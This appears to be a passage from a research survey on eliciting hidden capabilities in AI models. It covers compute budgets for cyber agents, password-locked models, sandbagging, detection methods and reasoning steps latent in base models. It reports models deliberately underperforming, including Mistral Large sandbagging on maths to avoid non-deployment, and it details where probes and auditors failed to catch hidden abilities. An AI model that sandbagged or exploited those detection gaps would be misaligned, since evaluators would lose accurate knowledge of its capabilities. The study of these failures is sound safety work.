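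AISI has since built harder tests. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* described a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Differences between models can evidently be as large as differences between budgets.

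### Where larger budgets help less

The March results covered only cyber tasks, and AISI had too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. AISI mentioned that METR's results suggested less benefit on some software tasks, which fits METR's test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five more benchmarks to study other fields. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest they tried. The last column gives the gain per doubling of the budget, because the budget increases differ so much.

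| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

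Terminal-Bench's small total gain is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the new limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. FrontierMath's figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

AISI's explanation is that more budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling agents in some attempts whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added about 25 points to the first answer's score with this feedback and 9 points without it. The cyber agents always learned whether they had succeeded, which is realistic for tasks with a flag but may not be for other work.

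Testers can also choose between spending the tokens on one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the largest budget into ten attempts helped on average on all five of these benchmarks, though only slightly on some. The newest models usually gained less. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, agents improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than independent restarts with the same number of tokens. Using a single very long attempt can therefore underestimate a model too, so an assessor would do better to try both.

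### Five ways to improve an agent without outside help

AISI and Irregular gave their agents larger budgets but did not try to improve the agents for the tasks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker with a small budget could achieve by also improving the agent. The attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no expert advice, only a signal showing whether an attempt had succeeded.

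They argue that cybersecurity suits this kind of improvement unusually well. Success is often obvious, because the intruder either gains access or doesn't, so it is possible to pick out a good attempt from many bad ones. One success may be enough to do the damage, and the potential profit can justify paying for many failures.

An attacker with a private copy of a program can start every attempt from the same state. A live system may lock an account or increase its monitoring after a failed attempt, so the attacker may realistically get only one chance. Wei and colleagues therefore measured pass@k for systems that can be reset and single-attempt success for those that can't.

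They studied five methods:

- Repeated sampling, in which the agent attempts the same task again from the beginning.
- More rounds of interaction, so that each attempt can last longer.
- Prompt refinement. After a failure, the same model reads the record of the attempt and revises the instructions for the next one.
- Self-training, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
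- Workflow refinement, in which the model proposes changes to the agent's sequence of planning, reasoning and tool use, and keeps track of how well each version does on practice tasks.

Self-training is the only one of these that changes the weights. The other four produce scaffold gains.

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, mainly on InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a security competition for high-school students. They removed ten broken tasks, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the final test. A single attempt of up to 20 rounds succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average. The best method raised this score by more than 40 per cent, using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor (or the equivalent) at a cost of less than $36. A relative gain of 40 per cent would mean solving about 29 of the 36 tasks instead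 of 21.

The improvement is less surprising than the headline figure makes it sound. The largest gains came in the resettable case, where a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, but the baseline allowed only one attempt. If an agent had a 58 per cent chance of solving each task in one attempt, two independent attempts would raise that to 82 per cent by the retry formula, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent. The real agent's chances varied from task to task, so extra attempts helped it less than this.

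Prompt refinement did better than plain repetition on the same budget, even though the budget covered up to 33 plain attempts of 20 rounds but at most 15 attempts with refinement. It also did better when the number of attempts was the same. The agent benefited from its record of failure as well as from extra chances, so a pass@k score based on plain repetition isn't an upper limit on what retries can achieve, even with a perfect signal of success.

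The methods that prepare the agent in advance used more of the budget. Self-training took about 7 of the 8 hours, including the final test. Its training data came from only 33 successful attempts, and the resulting model did better than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. Training for twice as long improved single attempts on the practice tasks, but the model's attempts became less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Workflow refinement took about two hours per round and gave erratic results, although it found a better scaffold than the original.

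These preparations matter most against a system that allows only one attempt, because repeated sampling and prompt refinement are then impossible. The agent can still take more rounds within that attempt, but on the test tasks, going beyond 40 rounds brought no further benefit. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, a common weakness in models of that generation.

The gain would probably be a different size on current models, which are much stronger than Qwen2.5-32B. Many would solve most high-school tasks on the first attempt. Wei and colleagues also tried only simple methods on a very small budget, so an attacker with more money or expertise could do better on harder tasks. They recommend that assessors increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. AISI's experience suggests that this will be difficult for recent models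 on cyber tasks, because the scores of all ten were still rising at 50 million tokens.

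## Models trained to hide an ability, and whether inspection finds it

An assessor can look for unused ability inside the network instead of changing the program around the model. It is usually hard to tell whether such a search has worked, because nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model. Some researchers have therefore built test cases with a known answer by training a model to do badly at something it can do well. They then check whether a method can find or restore the hidden ability.

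Finding an ability that a model was trained to hide is about the easiest test that inspection could face. The whole ability is in the weights, so an inspector does not have to guess which smaller abilities a future scaffold might combine. The researchers also know how large the hidden ability is, so they can check the inspector's answer against it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't provide the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting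 a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know the prompt that brings it out.

The researchers hid capabilities by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and poorly when it did not. Anyone with the password can measure what such a model can do. The researchers then tried to get the same performance without the password.

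The main method was to fine-tune the model on correct solutions. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem step by step, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have mainly restored an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information and is easy to memorise.

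Training on problems from one subject also usually restored performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weak model that was often wrong, performance usually stayed well below the level the password unlocked, no matter how many the researchers used. This is a problem for anyone testing a very capable model, because its hidden ability might exceed that of the best available demonstrator.

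Without good solutions to train on, the researchers could reward the model for correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. This often recovered the hidden ability, but only if the locked model was sometimes right. In maths, a model locked to a very low standard gave so few correct answers that there was little to reward.

These locks may also be easier to remove than any that arise naturally. In an artificial task with very small networks, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

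### Five models and a team of investigators

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals its ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could catch it.

One team built five models to be hard to tell apart. Two were password-locked, and the other three were honest, meaning nobody had trained them to underperform. A second team received the weights, test results and transcripts, but did not know which models were password-locked or how they had been trained. The second team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be honest.

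The tests covered general reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and InterCode CTF, a set of student security challenges that Wei and colleagues also used. Of the two models trained to hide abilities, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on the security challenges.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three honest models more than 90 per cent likely to be hiding something. They correctly accused Oak, but wrote that Cedar, which was also hiding something, was the only model fit for deployment.

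They then had another 80 person-hours, with training allowed. This time they recognised Cedar and cleared one honest model, but they also lowered their estimate for Oak to 49 per cent, which counted as a miss. Their final result was two out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each model. (The percentages probably exaggerate their confidence, because winning required at least 90 per cent for every hiding model and at most 50 for every honest one.)

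The table compares their four main methods. Some of the results come from checks that the researchers made after the game.

| Method | Cedar (hid many abilities) | Oak (hid one) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain | 8-point gain on the hidden task | Gains often as large |
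| Deception probes | High scores on many tasks | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
| Training on one correct solution | Restored the abilities | Restored the ability, but only after the game | Sometimes improved too |

Transcripts were misleading in both directions. An automated reader accused an honest model partly because its score of 49.9 per cent on the science questions seemed suspiciously close to half. Another honest model was weaker than its size suggested, and the investigators mistook its genuine failures for deliberate ones. In an earlier trial with simpler models, reading transcripts had exposed one of the two models that were hiding an ability, and the investigators had accused none of the honest ones.

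Most of the mistakes in the first phase came from prompting. The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some with no obvious relevance, such as Bible verses. They expected hiding models to gain much more than honest ones, but one honest model gained more than Cedar. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the known honest model was a poor guide to a normal gain.

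### What the probes detected

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a network's activations. The investigators used simple true and false statements to train theirs to distinguish a model playing an honest character from the same model playing a dishonest one. They then applied the probes to the activations from the tests.

Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, and later checks showed that they were lower when the prompt contained the password. No other model produced such a consistent signal. But the probes also responded to harmless habits of wording in an honest model. A second honest model looked deceptive because of the ordinary conversations the investigators had chosen as a baseline. The effect disappeared when they used a larger and more varied baseline.

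Oak's probe scores did not rise even when the investigators told it to underperform, so the investigators rightly ignored those scores. However, they had little confidence in probes generally and gave too little weight to the correct signal from Cedar. After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of deliberate underperformance. These did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak.

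Even with an accurate deception probe, an assessor would not have known which ability a model was hiding or how much of it. A high score suggests only that the model is holding something back.

### One correct solution

In the second phase, the investigators chose a problem that a model had struggled with and fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solution. They trained on that solution repeatedly, tested the model at each stage and kept the best version. This restored Cedar's hidden performance. They ran out of time to try the method on security challenges during the game, but afterwards, training on one solution raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

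It also improved some honest models. One gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Keeping the best of several versions would inflate such gains a little, since some versions score higher by luck. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent on tic-tac-toe, but the training example supplied this gain. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model could repeat the sequence in the solution.

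The method is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something else.

Training on a different kind of task helped Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak. If a model hides only one ability, an evaluator may therefore need correct examples of that ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in earlier studies, improved none of them.

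Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into training models on correct examples before testing them for dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This makes sense because restoring an ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it. An honest model's improvement after training is a false alarm in a search for sandbagging, but it still helps developers estimate what the model can do, as long as the model hasn't just memorised an answer. The approach is harder to use for open-ended work such as research, where perhaps nobody can write an ideal solution. Training a reasoning model to copy another model's answers could also disrupt its reasoning.

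The game can't provide a reliable detection rate because it involved one team of investigators and both hiding models came from the same original Llama model. A model that sandbagged because of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, since it could reveal the sandbagging in what it writes, or harder, if it adapted to resist the investigators.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to detect hidden abilities that doesn't require correct solutions. The researchers added small random numbers to a model's weights and repeated the test. This should mostly lower the score of an ordinary model. But if a model is hiding an ability, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the ability, so the score would rise before it falls.

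They increased the noise in about 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The ratio can't fall below 1, because the search includes a noise level of zero. It was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models, and between 1.18 and 10.3 when the researchers instructed the same models to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of about 3 and 5.

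The largest ratios partly reflect how low the models scored before noise was added. A tenfold improvement is possible only from a starting score of 10 per cent or less, and these models had instructions to get most questions wrong. A model that hides its ability but still answers half the questions correctly cannot have a ratio above 2.

In a more natural case, Tice and colleagues asked Mistral Large to do its best on school maths problems, but showed it a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 20 of 30 problems. Two versions of the model with noise added solved all 30. The note had often appeared in the model's written reasoning as a reason to give a wrong answer, so a reader could have caught this case without adding noise.

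The method worked much less well on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried it only afterwards, when they already knew the answers. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. This difference is probably real, but individual results overlapped so much that an investigator could learn very little from a single ratio.

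Testing noisy versions of a model would also be expensive for long agent tasks. Trying 500 versions once each would cost about $5,000 per task, at the roughly $10 per attempt that AISI paid in its cyber tests.

### Steering and selected attention heads

One more targeted technique, steering, adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs that should make a behaviour more or less likely. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a new type designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both types, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant type. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

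Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, had more success by switching off parts of the network. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text. The method works as follows:

1. Give the model the same questions under two conditions, one in which it answers honestly and one in which it underperforms.
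2. Record the output of every head just before the model answers.
3. Measure how closely each pair of heads varies together from question to question, and keep the strongest quarter of these links.
4. Sort the heads into groups that are closely linked when the model is honest.
5. Find the heads that lose the most links within their group when the model underperforms, and set their output to zero.

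Instructions to underperform weakened the links within groups in all four models the researchers tested, and did so more than rewording the honest prompt. When told to underperform on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Mistral-24B scored about 24 per cent. Its score rose to 53 per cent when the researchers switched off the selected heads, but was about 22 per cent when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by no more than 1.25 points in any of the four models.

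The method is hard to apply mainly because it needs a comparison condition in which the model answers honestly. An evaluator can easily arrange this for a model that underperforms only when instructed to, but doesn't have the password for a password-locked model. As a substitute, Niyigaba and colleagues started the locked model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer. The evaluator must therefore already know a way to bring out some of the ability.

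On two ordinary password-locked models, the opening phrase alone gave scores of 57 and 50 per cent, and switching off heads as well added less than a point. Five worked examples in the prompt did slightly better than the phrase. Noise injection reached only about 16 per cent, and fine-tuning the whole model reached 28 and 18. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that multiple-choice tasks need many more fine-tuning examples, which may explain why fine-tuning did poorly here when a single solution worked in the auditing game.

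The method's clearest advantage was on one of the resistant models from *The Elicitation Game*. The researchers trained small adjustments to the selected heads instead of switching them off, and the model scored 39 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the best alternative. Cedar scored 81 per cent with the selected heads switched off, and 73 per cent when the heads were chosen by a simpler measure. The Cedar scores don't show how much ability either version restored without the unaltered model's score on the same questions.

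Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that the weakened links cause the underperformance. Switching off the selected heads also moved the model's activations towards their honest pattern, but this shift too could be a side effect.

Anyone who can switch off a model's attention heads or steer its activations can usually fine-tune it as well. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that this applies to its own interventions, which need access to the weights. Such methods would therefore be most useful where nobody has good examples to fine-tune the model on.

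### A suppressed ability and an unassisted one

Most of these methods rely on the model having a mechanism that holds the ability back. Noise has to disrupt that mechanism, a deception probe has to pick up signs of it, and the attention-head method has to compare the model with and without it. A model that merely lacks a good scaffold has no such mechanism.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, gpt-4.1-mini showed no sign of suppressing its ability when it made a wrong move. Even a perfect method for removing suppression would have left its error rate unchanged, and the scaffold would still have needed voting to correct the mistakes.

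GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the case of a model trained to hide an ability, because Astra did have an ability that the test failed to show. But the cause was the way the Standard scaffold handled memory, not suppression in the weights. An inspector who searched the weights for suppression and found none could have wrongly concluded that 62.7 per cent was the best Astra could do.

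Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning for elicitation doesn't help estimate the gains from tools and scaffolds, and that password-locked models can only show whether a method finds abilities that a prompt could also bring out.

Fine-tuning may provide some of the same gains as scaffolding, since it also improved honest models. An example solution might teach a model to use the right format or check its work, and a scaffold can enforce both. None of these experiments measured how much of a scaffold's gain fine-tuning would reproduce.

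An assessor who finds no sign of sandbagging can rule out one possible explanation for a low score, but still doesn't know how much the model would gain from a larger budget or a better scaffold. To predict those gains from the network itself, the assessor would have to look for abilities a scaffold could use, such as carrying out single steps reliably or noticing a mistake.

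## Reasoning steps found inside models before reasoning training

The strongest evidence that a network can hold parts of an ability it does not yet show comes from base models, which have only learned to continue text. Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model by training it to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Researchers have compared models before and after this training, and in some cases they raised a base model's score almost to the reasoning model's level without changing the base model's weights. These base models are a more natural test than password-locked models because nobody trained them to hide anything.

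Reasoning training is usually reinforcement learning (RL) or distillation. RL rewards the model for correct final answers, and distillation trains it to imitate reasoning that a stronger model has written.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its success rate rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Its responses doubled in length to about 6,500 tokens, and the word "Wait", which often introduces a check of earlier work, appeared 5.7 times per response instead of 0.3. Either the training taught the model how to check its work, or the base model already could and the training made it do so more often.

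### Triggering reasoning steps in a base model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested the second explanation. The researchers first identified the kinds of step that reasoning models take in 430,122 sentences of reasoning about 12,102 test questions. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence and grouped the results with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Another language model then read examples from each group and described what the sentences did, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. Between 10 and 20 groups covered the reasoning fairly well. A language model also graded the groups, but the researchers had not yet checked its grades against human judgement.

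For each kind of step, they then looked for a steering vector, a direction to add to the base model's activations. They gave the base model the text that came just before a typical example of the step, and an optimiser adjusted the vector until the reasoning model's next sentence became likely and the base model's own continuation became unlikely. They also trained one general vector on random samples of reasoning to capture its overall style.

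In the final test, the base model generated the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. At each token, the software used the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step should come next. It added the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations at several strengths, then kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability.

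The main measure was the share of the gap between the two models that this hybrid recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
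|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (QwQ-32B) | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 12.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the hybrid recovered up to 82 per cent of the gap, but that was 1.8 points out of 2.2. Only Llama-3.1-8B had a large gap, 46 points, and the hybrid recovered 56 per cent of it.

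The 91 per cent figure comes from the only pair whose reasoning model was trained with RL. When the same base model was paired with a distilled reasoning model, the hybrid recovered 57 per cent. This may be because RL starts from what the model itself can write, while distillation can add methods and knowledge from a stronger model. But one RL pair is too little evidence to confirm this, and on GSM8K the order of the two pairs was reversed, though the gaps there were less than 4 points.

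### What the reasoning model contributed

Venhoff and colleagues argue that reasoning models mainly learn when to use steps the base model already knows. They tested this on QwQ-32B and its base model by removing or randomising parts of their method. The complete method raised the base model's score from 63.4 to 84.4 per cent. Most of that gain came from a general vector that pushes the base model towards the style of reasoning text, which raised the score to 76.8 on its own. Choosing the kind of step at random gave 77.8, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones gave 77.2. Choosing the right step at the right time therefore added 6.6 points over choosing at random.

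The reasoning model also picked between candidate tokens, as well as choosing the timing, and this can help a lot. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote about 8 per cent of the tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. With this help, the small model recovered most of the larger model's performance and did better than its own post-trained version. It is unlikely that all of this ability was in the small model's weights. The two models disagreed most near the start of a response, often over words that set the plan.

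Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested where to intervene in a base model's output separately from which token to put there. They compared the base model's most likely next token with the RL-trained model's, and used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two differed. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL. When they used the same rule to find the positions but kept the base model's top choice there, success reached only 14.7 per cent instead of 18.4, so knowing where to intervene was not enough.

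Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid gave its guide less power than this, since the guide could only choose among tokens that the steered base model produced. Random vectors also added almost nothing to the general vector, which suggests that the guide's choices alone do not explain the result. (Weak random vectors may have given it few different tokens to choose from, however.)

Another objection is that a trained vector could carry the solution itself. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes work in which a single optimised vector made a language model with fixed weights produce any chosen sequence. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied the idea to GPT-2, with a separate vector for each sentence. So finding a vector that produces a behaviour does not prove that the model already had the ability. Venhoff and colleagues have a good answer to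 the extreme version of this objection. They used only 15 vectors, trained on questions from a different test, and these could not have contained the solutions to hundreds of maths problems.

Supplying the first word of the response can recover some of the gain from RL without any vectors. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of that gain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used RL to train steering vectors while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt instead gave about three quarters of that vector's gain.

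*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that two fixed opening tokens can bring a base model close to the performance of its RL-trained counterpart. It traces such cues to the training data, where replacing a cue with an arbitrary token made that token work as a cue. The base model had presumably learned from text in which the original words introduced careful reasoning. The opening tokens were not enough on AIME, where later choices by the RL-trained model added another 5.2 points. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce that benefit.

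### A direction that only the reasoning model used

Venhoff and colleagues' result suggests that a base model can carry out many reasoning steps if something triggers them. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model questions its current approach or answer and tries another. They found that the base model had an ingredient of this behaviour but not the behaviour itself.

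They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from it by distillation. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran the same text through the base model and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those places. The direction they wanted was a simple difference:

v = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations overall

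Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. A direction taken from the reasoning model itself had an effect about as strong, and the two directions were similar (0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues think the direction represents some concept more abstract than the word "wait", and that training connected this concept to a new response. The direction did not work simply by making "wait" more likely. The concept could be doubt about the current answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering three reasoning models towards confidence, after they had proposed an answer, reduced the number of further proposals by about four and shortened the response by about 1,300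 tokens. It is unknown whether this confidence direction is the reverse of the one Ward and colleagues found.

Both studies used this pair of Llama models. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid closed more than half of the gap between the two models on grade-school maths, but almost none of it on competition problems. The base model evidently had some of what reasoning requires, but not nearly enough for harder problems.

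An older study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), found a closer relation between old and new abilities in small networks whose abilities the researchers controlled. For example, they built a network that counted one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could keep its old counter and add a constant. The researchers call such an addition a wrapper.

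In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning usually left the original ability in place and added a wrapper around it. A simple probe could still read the old answers from the activations. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old behaviour, and a little further training also brought it back quickly. They therefore counted a network as having an ability if a simple readout at some layer gives the right result for every relevant input, whatever the network outputs. This definition suits an inspector who knows which result to look for, as they did because they had chosen the tasks. Later work on large models is consistent with the idea that training reuses what is already there, but these toy counting tasks can't establish how often this happens in a large model.

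### Finding an ingredient and forecasting an ability

Someone with only the base model could not have repeated these searches, because the researchers started from behaviour they already knew and worked backwards to its components. Ward and colleagues needed the reasoning model's text to know where backtracking would occur. Venhoff and colleagues took the kinds of step, the target sentences and the timing from reasoning models.

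*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) reports an especially successful steering experiment on models with two modes, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The average difference in activations between the modes gave a single direction. Adding this direction in direct mode reproduced 92 to 110 per cent of the best gain that post-training had achieved in that mode. Across nine post-trained versions, reversing the shift that training had caused removed an average of 54.5 per cent of the gain. This is good causal evidence about where the gains came from, but here too the models already showed the ability in their reasoning mode.

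An inspector searching without such a guide would face far too many possibilities. Ward and colleagues' direction was active in many different contexts, and it did not reliably indicate backtracking even in the reasoning model. Nothing in the base model marked it as important. Even with a complete list of the kinds of reasoning step, the inspector would not know how to combine them. With 15 kinds of step, a 20-step solution has 15^20, or about 3 × 10^23, possible sequences, many of which might work.

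Directions also transfer unreliably between models. Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between related versions of the same model. In one case, the transferred vectors gave 94 per cent of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors. In another, they made the receiving model perform worse.

These studies also have a selection problem, because they mostly start with training that worked and look for its origins. To use an ingredient as a warning sign, an assessor would need to know how often it also appears in base models that improve little with reasoning training. If nearly every base model has a direction that training could use for backtracking, an assessor who finds it in a new model learns almost nothing about how well that model will reason.

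To make a real forecast, an inspector would have to examine a base model without access to a reasoning model's text, identify the steps that training or a scaffold could combine, and predict the resulting score. Someone else would then build the system and test it. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one from a simpler method, such as sampling many answers from the base model and counting the correct ones.

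*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small base model got wrong in its default answer but right after RL. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. The paper also identified internal features that the model's arithmetic depended on, but adding them directly to the base model's activations recovered only a small part of the gain from RL.

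### What carries over to scaffolds

A scaffold can bring out some of the same abilities as reasoning training, but without changing the model's weights. It can start the model's response with a cue, as in the experiments with "Alright" and "To". It can also have the model attempt a problem 64 times and keep a correct answer, provided it has a way to check answers. In both cases the model already had the ability, and an assessor can test for it with little effort and without looking inside the network.

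Activation steering is a less reliable guide to what scaffolds can add. Most scaffolds can change only the text a model receives, and a given steering direction may have an effect that no prompt can reproduce. RL also adjusts the weights used in every forward pass, so it can create connections that no prompt would produce. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the base model needed training before it could respond to the direction. A scaffold builder might get around this by writing a program that checks the model's work and has the model try again, but inspecting the activations would not reveal that program.

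The experiments also leave out much of what scaffolds provide. The tests were self-contained maths problems with no tools to call or files to reread, so they cannot show what a model would do with new information, or how much it could compute over thousands of calls with its results stored outside the network. The hybrid models do resemble one kind of scaffold, in which a stronger model helps a weaker one. Part of the gain then comes from the stronger model, and an inspector who had only the weaker model could not measure that part.

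### Predictions made before training

A few researchers have tried to predict the results of RL from the starting model's behaviour. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from several points in a model's original training. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. However, on the logic puzzles in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the strongest starting model did not produce the strongest model after RL.

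Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes a more detailed forecast, with all measurements and classifications completed before anyone sees the results of training. An assessor first samples many complete answers and counts how often the model succeeds. The assessor then takes a correct solution from another source, breaks it into elementary skills and tests each one separately. The combination of results gives the prediction:

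- If the model has the skills and sometimes produces a complete solution, RL should make its successes more frequent.
- If it has the skills but almost never combines them successfully, RL may teach it to do so, or may find no successes to reward.
- If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first.

Qu tried this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some versions could perform every skill reliably but still failed to improve with RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After modest training on combining the skills, enough for them to succeed occasionally, RL produced large gains. A forecast based on a full inventory of skills would have been wrong for the versions that failed.

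Qu's test uses no activations, and it predicts the effect of RL, which can only reward solutions the model produces. A scaffold can join the steps itself, as one did in the Tower of Hanoi, so counting the model's complete solutions would have given the wrong forecast there.

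## Predicting success from a model's activations before it starts work

Qu tested a model's skills one at a time. Other researchers give a model a problem, record its activations before it writes anything, and use them to try to predict whether its answer will be right. An assessor would need to forecast a model's behaviour from its internals before the behaviour appears, and this is the closest existing work to that.

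### How to train a success probe

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did this for maths and programming problems. They used probes, the same kind of small classifier that the investigators in the auditing game used to look for deception. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on each problem several times and check the answers. The researchers used five runs for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 50 for smaller models.
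2. Turn the results into a label. This can be the success rate over all the runs, or a yes-or-no result such as whether the most common of five answers was right.
3. Put each problem through a single forward pass and record the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the first token of the answer.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the label from these activations.
5. Repeat this for different layers and positions, and keep the version that does best on problems set aside for the purpose.
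6. Test that version on problems that played no part in the earlier steps.

For a yes-or-no label, the formula of a linear probe is:

P(success) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

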